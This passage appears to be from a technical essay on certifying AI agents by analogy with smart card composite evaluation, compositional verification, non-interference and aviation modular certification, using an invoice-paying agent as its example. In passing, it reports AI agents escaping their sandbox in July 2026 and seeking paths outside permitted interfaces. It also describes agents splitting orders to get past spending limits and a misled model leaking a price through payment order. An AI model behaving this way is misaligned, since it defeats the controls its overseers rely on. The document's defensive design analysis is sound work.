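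Composed evaluation also assumes that developers add almost nothing to connect the certified parts. This assumption fits AI agents poorly, because they usually need a lot of code to link the model with the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank. Schwarz and colleagues saw one advantage in composed evaluation, which is that suppliers can develop their components independently and combine them late. This helps when somebody has to replace a part. But they chose composite evaluation for the gateway.

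### Composite evaluation: how a smart card gets its certificate

Composite evaluation comes from the smart card industry. The chip maker first gets a certificate for the chip and its library of cryptographic functions. Another company writes the card's software, which has to switch on and configure many of the chip's protections, so careless software can make the card insecure even if the chip is secure. Evaluators then assess the chip and software together. The card receives an evaluation assurance level (EAL), which a bank can compare with that of any other product, and it can be rated as resistant to attackers with the highest attack potential. The card's EAL normally cannot exceed the chip's.

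The Joint Interpretation Library's guide for evaluators, *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018), describes the procedure in detail. The COMP package adds five checks to the usual evaluation.

The evaluators first compare the chip's Security Target with the card's. They sort the chip's certified functions into those the card doesn't use, those it uses as services and those that protect it in the background, such as tamper resistance. They check that the chip's certificate covers what the card needs. For example, a card that needs RSA, a common method of encryption and signing, with 2,048-bit keys is compatible with a chip certified for 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys. They also look for conflicts between the two documents' threats, objectives and assumptions.

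The design check concerns the chip's user guidance. The guidance might tell programmers to run a sensitive calculation twice and compare the results, in case an attacker has disturbed the chip. The software developer has to show that the card does this, or explain why the card is secure without the repeated calculation.

The integration check confirms that the evaluated version of the software is on the certified version of the chip, with the prescribed settings. It also covers delivery, because somebody could tamper with a chip or its software on the way to the factory that combines them.

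The next step is functional testing of the assembled card. Some tests are only possible on an emulator, a program that imitates the chip, but the evaluators also need results from real cards. The evaluators don't repeat the chip's own functional tests.

Finally, the evaluators attack the finished card, using what the chip's evaluators learned. If they cannot tell whether a weakness lies in the chip or the software, they can ask for "open samples", chips on which they can load their own test programs. Schwarz and colleagues explain that if the evaluators find the software has created a new weakness in the chip, either one of the other four checks should have failed or the chip's certificate does not cover everything the card needs.

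Evaluators can repeat the same procedure for higher layers. A certified chip and operating system can together become the base for a payment application, and the application's evaluators do not have to start again from the chip.

### The hand-over report and its age limit

The card's evaluators need to know how the chip's evaluators attacked the chip, but the full technical report contains trade secrets. The chip's evaluators therefore write a shorter report for them. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, this report covers the chip's basic design, the configuration they examined, the chip's delivery, the attacks they considered and the results. If the card's software has to defend against an attack, the report must describe the attack in enough detail for the card's evaluators to reproduce it.

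The software developer does not receive this report and works from the chip's user guidance instead. The chip's evaluators must therefore ensure that each recommendation in the report also appears as a requirement in the guidance. Otherwise the card could fail its evaluation because of advice that its developer never saw. The chip maker controls who receives the report, usually under a confidentiality agreement, so the procedure depends on its cooperation.

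The report also goes out of date, because attackers find new methods. If it is more than 18 months old when the card's evaluators submit the results of their attacks, the certification body will generally ask for a reassessment. Someone then has to renew the analysis of the chip's weaknesses, or the body that certified the chip has to confirm that its result still holds. For a product with several layers, the 18-month limit applies to the oldest report. The certification body can ask for a reassessment sooner if attack methods have changed greatly.

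The card's certificate still depends on the chip's after the evaluation. If the chip loses its certificate, the card's is in doubt too, even if nobody has found a fault in the software.

### Two ways to map the procedure onto the invoice agent

A cloud provider could certify a platform made up of a sandbox and a permission layer. The sandbox blocks network traffic except to listed destinations, and the permission layer stores the bank credential and releases it only to the payment gate. The gate would be the dependent component. Alternatively, the company that trains the model could certify it as the base, with the developer's instructions, including the €5,000 ceiling, as the dependent component.

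| Condition | Sandbox and permission layer as base | AI model as base |
|---|---|---|
| The base has a suitable certificate | Possible, because both are conventional software | Doubtful above the lowest levels |
| The Security Targets are compatible | The base promises that only the gate can use the credential | The base would have to promise that the model obeys spending limits |
| The design follows the base's guidance | Evaluators can check a rule such as "run the gate and the model under separate accounts" | Evaluators can check the wording of the instructions, but good wording does not guarantee obedience |
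| The versions and settings are correct | Yes, if the provider announces its changes | Only if the provider keeps the certified build available |
| Evaluators can test and attack the whole | Yes, and they can repeat a successful attack | Yes, but results vary from run to run |
| The dependent part relies only on certified functions | Yes, with some care | Hardly ever |

#### The sandbox and permission layer as base

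If the sandbox is the base, the model can stay outside the evaluation, as in the draft Security Target, even though it runs on the same platform. The Joint Interpretation Library allows unevaluated software on a certified base if the evaluators show that this software cannot interfere with the evaluated part. For the invoice agent, the evaluators would have to show that the model cannot change the gate's rule file, read the bank credential or approve its own payments.

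The integration check, which compares the actual settings with the prescribed ones, could catch misconfigured environments like those of summer 2026. But the evaluator checks only one installation, so each buyer would still have to repeat the comparison on its own system.

The sandbox also has to resist a strong attacker, because the attacker may be the model running inside it. An Enhanced-Basic rating would be hard to defend after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, which is a good reason to prefer composite over composed evaluation.

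The experience of EURO-MILS supports the same choice. Its gateway ran on a separation kernel, a small operating system core that keeps programs apart, much as a sandbox does. Composed evaluation examines the calls that one component makes to another, but the kernel isolates a program without the program calling it. Composite evaluation can account for isolation because it examines the whole design. Even so, Schwarz and colleagues found the standard's terminology poorly suited to describing isolation, so a Security Target for an agent's sandbox might be awkward to write.

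#### Why uncertified functions matter

The dependent component may rely only on platform functions that are within the platform's certified part. Without this rule, the €5,000 ceiling could fail.

Suppose the payment gate keeps its running totals in the cloud provider's database, and the provider's certificate covers the sandbox and the permission layer but not the database. The agent sends two orders of €3,000 for the same invoice at the same time. The database returns an out-of-date total of zero for both, so the gate allows both, and the firm pays €6,000 without approval. The sandbox, the permission layer and the gate all worked as their evaluators said they would.

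This arrangement could not receive a composite certificate under the rule. The developer could move the running totals into the gate, where the evaluators would examine how it handles simultaneous orders, or the provider could have its database certified. Either option would cost money, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to argue that the database is only storage.

Buyers also need to know which functions the certificate leaves out, because suppliers sometimes exclude important ones. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed a secure network interface. A sandbox provider could similarly certify its protection of files and exclude its control of network traffic. The developer of an agent running on that sandbox could not then use the certificate to support a claim that invoice data stays inside the firm.

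#### The AI model as base

If the model is the base, its Security Target might state that the model gives the developer's instructions priority over any text in a document. The evidence for this claim, as for any behavioural bound, would be a failure rate measured under particular conditions. A low assurance level for the model would also limit the agent's level, because the finished product normally cannot have a higher level than its base.

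Evaluators can test a chip before they know which software it will run, because the software does not change the circuits. Instructions don't change a model's weights either, but they can change its behaviour considerably. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues described earlier, a few extra sentences made some agents break rules they had previously kept. A result obtained with the provider's instructions is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave with the developer's.

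The rule on uncertified functions is an even greater obstacle. The invoice agent uses the model to read scanned documents, understand several languages, match names and recognise suspicious requests. If the certificate covers only resistance to hidden instructions in English text, it does not cover a forged Polish invoice that arrives as a scan. A smart card developer can list the chip's functions and avoid the uncertified ones, but nobody can separate a model's abilities this way because the same weights contribute to all of them. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude nearly every behavioural bound.

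A scheme owner could relax the rule for models, but the agent's certificate would then depend on abilities that no evaluator had examined. It would be more honest to test the complete agent and use the model's earlier results only to decide what to test.

The hand-over report would be useful even if the model had no certificate. The model's evaluators could list in it the forgeries and hidden instructions that had worked, and the agent's evaluators could try them against the finished agent. The provider might hesitate, since such a list would also help a fraudster. The 18-month limit would probably be too long here, because people find new ways to mislead models much more often than new ways to attack chips.

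### How often certified products reuse certified parts

Janovsky and colleagues measured reuse by searching the public documents of all 5,394 products certified up to November 2023 for the identification numbers of other certificates. Two researchers classified 400 of the 2,712 references by hand, and the team used those to train a program that sorted the rest. The program distinguishes reuse of a component from a reference to an earlier version of the product, and is wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

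By this count, 61.78 per cent of smart cards and their chips reuse a certified component. Among products unrelated to smart cards, the share is only 2.77 per cent, even though operating systems and databases are much more complex than bank cards. Composite evaluation has therefore worked on a large scale in one industry, where the products have similar layers and a few companies make most of the chips. It has much less of a record with products like AI agents.

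Reuse also concentrates risk. The ten components with the greatest reach affect 196 other products between them. In November 2023, the ten components that other products relied on most were all chips, often with a cryptographic library, and they affected 23 per cent of all smart cards with valid certificates. To see how far a serious flaw might spread, the team examined 15 groups of connected products and classified the references to the most widely used component in each. On average, a flaw in that component could affect about 70 per cent of its group. The team left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to analyse by hand.

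Suppose 1,000 firms use payment gates that different developers wrote independently, and each gate has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. About ten firms will have a flawed gate. If all 1,000 instead share one gate, and thorough evaluation has reduced the chance of a flaw to 0.5 per cent, the expected number falls to five, but either all 1,000 firms have a flawed gate or none do. A single buyer is better off with the shared gate, while an insurer that covers all the firms may not be.

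The age limit on earlier results has had mixed success. In composite evaluations of smart cards, the base's certificate was more than 18 months old in 1 per cent of Dutch cases, 19 per cent of French ones and 23 per cent of German ones. Some of these cases may be legitimate, because certification bodies do not always publish reassessments and a certificate's age can differ slightly from that of the hand-over report. French practice has improved, with only 4 per cent of cases over the limit since 2020.

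Products rarely rely on components whose certificates have already been archived. Janovsky and colleagues found 14 that did so when their own certificates were issued. In one case, eight certificates for versions of the same product listed an archived smart card, and the latest was issued almost three years after the card was archived. The researchers could not tell whether the suppliers had failed to update the documents or the evaluators had overlooked the card's age.

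### ROCA and EUCLEAK

An Infineon chip had the greatest reach of any component in the study, with 77 other certified products relying on it directly or indirectly. Its cryptographic library had a flaw known as ROCA, which researchers published in 2017. The library generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern, so for common key lengths an attacker could work out the secret key from the public one without physical access to the chip.

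A second flaw in Infineon's library, EUCLEAK, went unnoticed for even longer. It affected a digital signature method called ECDSA. To sign a message, the chip combines its permanent secret key *d* with a new secret number *k*. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where *h* is a fingerprint of the message and *N* is a public constant:

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Anyone who sees the message and signature knows everything in this equation except *k* and *d*. An attacker who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore calculate the permanent key:

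d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

The chip has to calculate *k⁻¹*, and on Infineon's chips the calculation time depended on the secret values involved. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) recovered these values by measuring the chip's electromagnetic radiation while it signed. An attacker needs a few minutes with the device, about €10,000 worth of equipment and roughly a day of computing. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts, and could in effect copy the device.

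Over the more than 14 years that the flaw existed, the affected chips and library went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN 4 or 5, the two highest grades. Most of these were already at the top grade, so requiring a more demanding level would not have helped. The flaw was in how Infineon had programmed the signature method, which was itself sound. The standard's scope therefore doesn't explain the failure, even though, as ISO/IEC state, it leaves the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms to others.

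Eighty evaluations would be reassuring if they had been independent. Suppose each had only a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw. The chance that all of them would miss it is

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017

or less than 2 per cent. Either each evaluation had a tiny chance of success, or the evaluators tended to overlook the same thing. The second explanation is at least part of it, because many of the evaluations covered successive versions of the same chips. One pair of closely related chips received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024. Evaluators of a new version naturally concentrate on what has changed, and this part of the library had apparently changed very little.

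Composite evaluation passes on such an oversight along with the results. The evaluators of a product built on one of these chips had to attack the finished product, but they could accept the chip's cryptography without repeating the earlier attacks. That saves money but removes a chance to notice the flaw. A sandbox shared by thousands of AI agents would carry the same risk. One remedy would be to have a different team attack a widely used base every few years without seeing the earlier reports.

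The evaluations may well have removed easier attacks than the one in EUCLEAK, though nobody can say how many without comparable chips that were never evaluated. Roche first looked for a weakness in the main calculation of the signature and found none, and the whole project took two years. He advises people to keep using their affected YubiKeys, because logging in without one is riskier than using an affected one.

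### Finding the affected products

Defenders of composite evaluation can reply that it makes flaws easier to trace. A certificate identifies the certified components the product relies on, so an analyst who learns of a flaw in a chip can look up the cards that contain it. Janovsky and colleagues make this argument themselves, and think the dense network of references between smart cards improves security. If each card had its own unevaluated chip library, copied from an unknown source, nobody could list the affected cards.

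The reply is largely right, but the records are harder to use than it suggests. The references are in documents written for people, so Janovsky and colleagues needed a trained program to sort them. A reference also doesn't establish that a product is vulnerable, because the product may never use the faulty function. Somebody has to find out which functions each product uses, and the descriptions are often too complex for a program to analyse.

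The response to EUCLEAK shows how long this takes. Roche informed Infineon and the German and French certification bodies in April 2024, and by late July Infineon had tested a repair. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security later issued three new certificates for repaired security chips of a type used in computers, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. It also concluded that the German identity card was not vulnerable, but it was still analysing other products based on Infineon's chips when it answered heise online's questions.

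Finding an affected product is also easier than fixing it. The office explained that manufacturers inform their own customers, who may be other manufacturers, so the information has to pass down the supply chain. Some products can be updated, but the owners of others can only manage the risk. A significant update may also require a new evaluation for certification, which can delay the repair.

Agents have an advantage here because their developers can usually replace software within hours. To use this advantage, a scheme would need a public, machine-readable register of which base each certified agent uses and which of the base's functions it relies on. The scheme would also need an agreed procedure for urgent repairs, like the change plans for medical devices. If someone then found a flaw in the permission layer, the cloud provider could identify the affected agents the same day.

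## Whether a system can be certified component by component

Even in a composite evaluation, somebody has to evaluate the finished product. It would be cheaper to skip that step and reason from the certificates alone: if each part of the agent meets its own requirement and the developer has joined the parts as specified, the agent meets its requirement.

Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, worked out when reasoning of this type is valid. In their model, each part i guarantees some property Mᵢ as long as its surroundings satisfy an assumption Eᵢ. The buyer wants the whole system to guarantee M, given an assumption E about the outside world. That requires three conditions, which have informal names here:

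- **Sufficiency.** If every part keeps its guarantee, the system keeps M: M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ ⇒ M.
- **Fit.** The outside world and the other parts together provide what each part assumes: E ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ ⇒ Eᵢ.
- **Conformity.** Each part keeps Mᵢ whenever its surroundings satisfy Eᵢ.

A certificate for a component is evidence only that the component meets the requirements it was assessed against. Someone still has to check whether the component is sufficient and suitable for the particular system, which they can't do until the other components are known.

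### Parts that rely on one another

This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning. It works well for the €5,000 ceiling when a payment gate enforces that ceiling. Suppose the model runs in a sandbox, and the gate holds the password to the sandbox's settings so that the gate can cut the model off after a stop command.

| Part | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Payment gate | It sends no order that takes an invoice above €5,000 without earlier approval, and it never loosens the sandbox's settings. | The model cannot alter the gate's totals or approvals. |
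| Sandbox | It keeps the model away from the gate's records and from the bank. | Nobody loosens its settings. |
| Model | None | None |

The outside assumption E is that the firm gives the bank credential only to the gate and shares the sandbox password with nobody else. Sufficiency then holds, because the agent can reach the bank only through the gate. The model comes with no guarantees, so it needs no certificate.

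Fit holds too, but the argument looks circular because the gate and the sandbox are each reliable only if the other is. Abadi and Lamport resolve this by considering which part could fail first. If the gate broke its guarantee first, the sandbox would have been working until then, so the gate's assumption would have been true. But a conforming gate does not fail while its assumption is true. The same reasoning applies to the sandbox, so neither can fail first. *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) makes the requirement stricter by allowing a part's guarantee to fail only after its assumption has failed. This prevents both parts from failing at the same moment, with each failure permitted by the other.

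The argument depends on identifying a moment when something goes wrong, so it does not work for promises that something will eventually happen. Abadi and Lamport illustrate this with two variables, c and d, both starting at 0. One program repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Each keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other does, and together they keep both at 0, as the reasoning predicts. Each program also eventually sets its variable to 1 if the other does, but together they leave both at 0 forever.

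A firm's payments could stall if the agent waited for a supplier check before releasing a payment, while the checking service waited for a released payment before starting the check. Each part would do what its developer promised, but the supplier would never get paid. A 30-day deadline would expose the fault under a stricter rule that required the checking service to finish on time even if the agent was still waiting on the last day. An evaluator could then show that the service does not meet this requirement. Abadi and Lamport's theorem does allow a part to promise that something eventually happens, provided its assumption about its surroundings is a safety property.

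Lamport later expressed doubts about the method in a paper titled *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. Someone with the complete design can often reason about the whole system directly. However, an agent's parts often come from companies that will not show one another their designs, so each company has to state what it assumes about the other parts.

### Three invoices of €4,000

Suppose the firm also has an ordering agent, which may not place an order above €5,000. The firm's rules also bar any supplier from receiving more than €10,000 a month without a director's approval. The ordering agent needs goods worth €12,000 and splits the purchase into three orders. The supplier sends three invoices of €4,000, and the payment gate pays them all.

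Every part has kept its limit, but the firm has broken its limit per supplier. That limit is an ordinary safety property, so assume-guarantee reasoning could have handled it. The missing condition is sufficiency, because three payments that are each within the gate's ceiling can add up to as much as €15,000:

a₁, a₂, a₃ ≤ 5,000 ⇒ a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 15,000

Further tests of the ordering agent or the gate would not reveal the problem, because neither has malfunctioned. An assessor could find it in minutes by comparing the parts' limits with the firm's rule, but only if the firm had disclosed the rule.

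When the groups of agents in the EAIR experiments exceeded their shared spending cap, it was nearly always in this way.

The firm can fix this by having the gate keep a running total for each supplier, provided the gate recognises a supplier that invoices under two names. If four offices each have their own gate, the firm can divide the limit among them:

L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ ≤ 10,000

If each office has a limit of €2,500, the limit for the whole firm follows from the four separate limits. But an office that needs €4,000 of goods will have to ask a director, even if the other three have bought nothing. A shared total would avoid that, but all four gates would depend on this new component, and somebody would have to evaluate how it handles simultaneous orders.

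### An agent that reads and an agent that sends

The firm might also divide a job between two agents for safety. The reading agent can open every supplier's price list but cannot send anything out of the firm. The sending agent writes to suppliers but cannot open the price lists. The firm's rule is that nothing goes out after a price list has been read. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, express a rule of this kind as a condition on a run t, where t[i] is the state at step i:

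¬∃ i < j: read(t[i]) ∧ send(t[j])

The reading agent never sends and the sending agent never reads, so each satisfies the rule against sending after a read, and an honest assessor could certify both. The firm then gives them a shared notebook. The reading agent notes that one supplier charges €90, and the sending agent asks another supplier to beat €90. The combined run breaks the rule because a read comes before a send, and a confidential price has left the firm.

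Here too, certifying each component is not sufficient to certify the system. Showing that one agent never sends and another never reads does not establish a rule about what the two do together. A monitor that watched both agents could enforce the rule, but it would block every letter to a supplier once either agent had looked at a price.

The firm's real aim is to keep confidential prices from influencing the letters. To certify that, an assessor would first have to decide whether the notebook is secret or public. If it is secret, the sending agent must write letters that do not depend on it. If it is public, the reading agent must keep prices out of it. Either way, one of the agents fails, although both passed the test for the original rule.

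### Leaks that no single run reveals

The requirement that secrets have no influence on what outsiders observe is called non-interference. In a version that Clarkson and Schneider take from earlier work by Goguen and Meseguer, every run t of the system must have a counterpart t′ with no secret inputs, in which outsiders observe the same events:

∀t ∈ T ∃t′ ∈ T: secret inputs(t′) = none ∧ public events(t′) = public events(t)

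Here T is the set of all runs the system can produce. An assessor cannot check this requirement on a single run, because a letter that mentions €90 might be a lucky guess. Whether the system meets the requirement depends on what the agent would have written if the price had been different.

Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. An ordinary property P is a set of acceptable runs, and a system whose full set of runs is T satisfies P if every run in T is also in P (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its full set of runs, and the system satisfies H if T is a member of H (T ∈ H).

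This difference matters when a developer changes an agent. If an agent keeps to the €5,000 ceiling in all of its possible runs, it will still do so after the developer has ruled out some of them. Non-interference can be lost that way. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and the choice among the three is unpredictable. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the developer makes the program more predictable by removing the first two options, it always outputs the secret. (This definition considers only which outputs are possible. Someone who saw many outputs of the original program might still work out the secret from their frequencies.)

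#### McCullough's counting devices

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines whether systems that are secure separately stay secure when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including McCullough, 1996) gives an example in which they do not. The example uses a security property closely related to non-interference, under which an outsider can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

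Device A receives and sends secret messages, and counts both. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", and then whether the count was odd or even. A is secure because an outsider can't learn anything about the secret inputs from this output. A can send a secret message of its own at any time, which changes the count. Device B works the same way and is also secure, but it waits for A's "stop" instead of sending its own.

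Now someone connects the two devices so that each receives the other's secret outputs. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If no secret message arrives from outside, the counts are equal and the devices announce the same word. Suppose three messages pass between them and one more reaches A from outside. A has counted four and announces "even", while B has counted three and announces "odd". Anyone who hears different words knows that a secret message came in from outside. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues point out that it is not difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

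The fault is that a secret message just before "stop" changes what a device announces. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes a stronger requirement, restrictiveness, that rules out this fault. A restrictive system responds to a public input the same way whether or not a secret input came immediately before it. McCullough proved that connecting restrictive systems produces a restrictive system, so a certifier could establish this property for the whole by checking the parts.

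#### Feedback

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, showed that several security properties of this family are not properties of single runs, so Abadi and Lamport's principle does not apply to them. McLean also found that these properties generally still hold when two systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the other, but generally do not hold with feedback, where the second system also sends something back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that composition without feedback preserves non-interference and gave a method for preserving it with feedback.

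Agents that hold a conversation or share a notebook have feedback between them, so they usually fall under the unfavourable case. McLean's own proposal, separability, is preserved under feedback, but it suits only systems in which public events cannot affect secret ones. An agent that receives an ordinary email and then searches confidential files for the answer does not meet that condition.

Brackin and colleagues also describe an arrangement that could suit AI models. An untrusted program needs no inspection if the surrounding system lets it receive only information at or below its own secrecy level and send only to recipients at or above that level. If every other component is restrictive, the whole system is too, and even a malicious program cannot leak anything. A model that had read the price lists could then write only to people entitled to see them.

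The invoice agent has to send the bank some information, so it also needs a trusted component that decides what may be sent. The outbound proxy could do this, with payment references generated from invoice numbers. Even then, a misled model might pay invoices in an order that encoded a price. The assessor would have to decide whether such a slow leak mattered.

### Adding up failure rates

A failure rate is also a claim about many runs, because no single payment can show that an agent fails on one invoice in 10,000. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point about a system's average response time over all its runs. An assessor can still add the failure rates of parts, with some care.

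Suppose an agent has 20 parts, and each fails in at most 0.1 per cent of tasks. The probability that at least one part fails during a task is no greater than the sum:

P(at least one part fails) ≤ p₁ + … + p₂₀ ≤ 20 × 0.001 = 0.02

If each of a system's 20 components fails in at most 0.1 per cent of tasks, the share of tasks in which any component fails is at most 2 per cent, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent and each component fails in exactly 0.1 per cent of tasks, the share is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 1.98 per cent. It is lower if the components tend to fail on the same tasks.

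This limit of 2 per cent applies to the agent only if the agent never fails when all its parts work. The three invoices of €4,000 show that it can. A complete formula therefore has another term:

P(agent fails) ≤ p₁ + … + p₂₀ + q

Here q is the probability that every part works and the agent still breaks the firm's rule. Testing the parts separately provides no information about q. If the ordering agent splits a large purchase in one task out of 20, q is 5 per cent, which is more than all the other terms combined.

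Each part also has to receive the kind of input the assessor tested it on. Suppose a fraud checker fails on 0.1 per cent of invoices typed by clerks but on 5 per cent of summaries written by another model. If the agent feeds it those summaries, the sum of the 20 parts' failure rates rises from 2 to 6.9 per cent. In a chain of models, each one's output is the next one's input, so a new build of the first model can invalidate the test results of later models that have not changed.

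The failure rates must also use the same unit. If an agent has 20 parts, each part acts ten times per task, and each part's failure rate is 0.1 per cent per action, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is 20 per cent per task.

An assessor also loses some information by adding certificates instead of test results. Suppose each of the 20 parts has a certificate for fewer than one failure in 10,000 tasks, with 95 per cent confidence. Adding the rates gives 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 per cent. Even that figure is doubtful, because any of the 20 certificates could be wrong.

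An assessor who sees the test results may be able to support a much stronger claim. If every part completed 29,956 independent trials without a failure, the probability of such a result was

(1 − p₁)ⁿ × … × (1 − p₂₀)ⁿ ≤ e^(−n(p₁ + … + p₂₀))

With n = 29,956, this is at most about 5 per cent if the rates add up to one in 10,000 or more, so the assessor can claim with about 95 per cent confidence that the sum is below one in 10,000. Suppliers should therefore publish their trial counts and failures with the certificate. Testing the assembled agent would still take only a twentieth as many trials and would include q, but other developers could not reuse the results.

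### Modular certification in aircraft and cars

Aircraft engineers have worked on component-by-component certification for decades. Each function, such as the autopilot, used to have its own computer. Modern aircraft save weight and money by running many functions on shared computers, so manufacturers would like to keep one program's approval when they change another. Rushby (2001) asks in *Modular Certification* whether this can be done safely.

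Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, begins by using Concorde's tyres to argue against certifying a system component by component. A tyre maker could test for the intended interactions between the tyres and the aircraft, which involve forces on the runway and heat from the wheels. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce a fuel tank in the wing. A description of the intended interactions does not include that danger, and the same tyre might be harmless on another aircraft. Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible.

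He then proposes it for a narrower case, software functions that share computers on a given aircraft, with three elements:

- **Partitioning.** A mechanism outside the programs prevents a faulty program from disturbing another's memory, computing time or communications.
- **Assume-guarantee reasoning.** The assessor certifies each program using only assumptions about the others.
- **Abnormal guarantees.** Each program also promises something weaker for situations in which its neighbours have failed.

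Partitioning protects aircraft software as the sandbox protects the payment gate, and both are needed because nobody can rely on a failed program to respect its limits. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* requires that components be unable to affect one another except through known interfaces, even if some are faulty or malicious. This is hard to ensure with AI agents because they may actively look for paths outside the permitted interfaces, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

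Abnormal guarantees are necessary because certification covers more than normal operation. The assessor also has to show that things cannot go badly wrong when other parts are already failing. For the payment gate, the guarantees might look like this:

| Level | Situation | What the gate guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything works | It pays up to €5,000 per invoice, and more with approval. |
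| 1 | The approval service is down | It pays up to €5,000 per invoice and holds the rest. |
| 2 | The running totals are unreliable | It pays nothing and records each request. |

To prevent what he calls a domino effect, Rushby requires a component with internal faults at level i to deliver guarantees at level i or better whenever all its neighbours do. An agent could easily violate this requirement. For example, if the gate drops to level 2 and refuses all payments, the model might retry thousands of times and overload the accounting system, which would then start returning old data to everyone else. Rushby also advises that no component should let another control its progress, so the gate should drop to level 1 if the approval service doesn't respond within a time limit.

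Rushby (2008), in *Formal Methods and Certification*, describes a real failure of this type. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost engine power and landed in Amsterdam with some tanks critically low on fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to control the output. Both had faults, and one could not send any output, but the system judged that one the healthier and put it in control. Further backups did not start because the computers had not reported that both had failed.

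#### Current practice

Aviation authorities certify the whole aircraft, as Rushby explained in 2003 in *Modular Certification Research Activities*. At the time, engineers were already reusing arguments about software informally, and the US authorities were drafting formal rules. The industry now has guidance for shared computers, including the standard DO-297 and a circular from the US aviation regulator (both listed in DiCamillo, 2025).

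Reusing certified software can save a lot of work. According to DDC-I's *Safety Critical Software Whitepaper Summary* (2026), verification accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the cost of developing the most critical aircraft software. DDC-I, which sells operating systems for such software, says that reusing a certified program together with its evidence can shorten integration on a related aircraft from 18–24 months to 6–9 months. The program must be exactly the same file, because recompiling it produces a new file that must be verified again. Even an unchanged program needs integration tests in its new setting.

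Car makers have a similar arrangement. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, a supplier can develop a part before it knows which car will use it. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, and the car maker has to confirm them. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives an example of such a contract in a form that software can check. The example contract assumes a target speed of at least 0 and less than 150. It guarantees that the car will not exceed a constant target speed and that its acceleration stays below a fixed limit.

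Schwarz and colleagues think security has been harder for car makers than functional safety. Cars can stay on the road for more than 20 years and need software updates throughout, but re-evaluating the entire car after each repair would cost too much. They consider a compositional approach the only practical alternative, but warn that a system assembled from secure parts is not necessarily secure.

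*Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* addresses autonomous systems that are too complex for current verification methods to reach the required level of certification. In its approach, engineers write a contract for each component, and a monitor checks the contracts while the system runs. The payment gate is a simple monitor of this type.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its components. In her view, accidents often happen even when every component meets its specification, because the components interact in dangerous ways. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs and software each behaved as designed, but the legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software interpreted as a touchdown, so it shut off the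 engines while the craft was still in the air.

Leveson's method therefore starts with the losses the owner wants to prevent and works down to the components, including the people. For the invoice agent, an analyst would start with "the firm pays a supplier too much" and look for every way this could happen. The analyst would soon find the three invoices of €4,000, and perhaps a manager who approves everything because the agent sends 200 requests a day, neither of which is covered by a certificate for the gate.

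Rushby's Concorde example supports Leveson's position, and the two agree on more than their conclusions suggest. They differ on whether engineers can confine all dangerous interactions to documented interfaces. Partitioning makes this plausible for programs on a shared aircraft computer, and it is plausible for the ceiling because money leaves the firm only through the bank. It is much less plausible for two agents that exchange free text, where any sentence can contain an instruction, a secret or a mistake.

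In Leveson's approach, a part's requirements come from the dangers of the particular system it belongs to. A supplier that certifies a payment gate for sale to thousands of firms has to write the gate's requirements before most of the systems that will use it exist. The certificate can still be useful, but each firm has to analyze its own system and check whether the gate's guarantees are the ones it needs.

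### Certifying applications built on language models

In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (2026), Bena and Anisetti of the University of Milan and their colleagues try to certify an application with several AI components. Because nobody can specify in advance exactly what a language model should output, their scheme lists many acceptable behaviours and connects them in a diagram of checks. The checks cover the model's original training, its adaptation to the task, its use, and the files or decisions it produces. The result of each check determines the next, and the application earns a certificate if at least one complete path through the diagram succeeds.

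They tested the scheme on software that inspects the security of cloud systems. It has three modules, which they assessed separately and for different properties:

| Module | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends which inspections to run | Choices do not depend on the order of the options | On average, 52 to 76 per cent of the choices changed with the order, depending on the model |
| Explains the results | A final-year school pupil could understand the text | Failed, because the vocabulary was too difficult |
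| Writes the files that launch the inspections | The files contain three mandatory security restrictions | One model always passed; an older one passed with two of four prompt styles |

The scheme provides no certificate for the combined application. A buyer would want to know whether the application runs the inspections the first module recommended and explains their results correctly. None of the three properties covers that, so they would not be sufficient even if all three modules had passed.

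The pass marks also need attention. In the test of the third module, a model generated ten files for each prompt style, and one secure file was enough to pass. The older model passed with one style although only 10 per cent of its files were secure. The second module also required only one success in several attempts, and Bena and colleagues point out there that developers commonly generate several outputs and use the best one. Such a pass mark is reasonable if another component reliably discards the insecure files, but somebody then has to check that it does, because the certificate depends on it. The rule would be absurd for a spending ceiling, because an agent that kept to the ceiling on one invoice in ten would pass.

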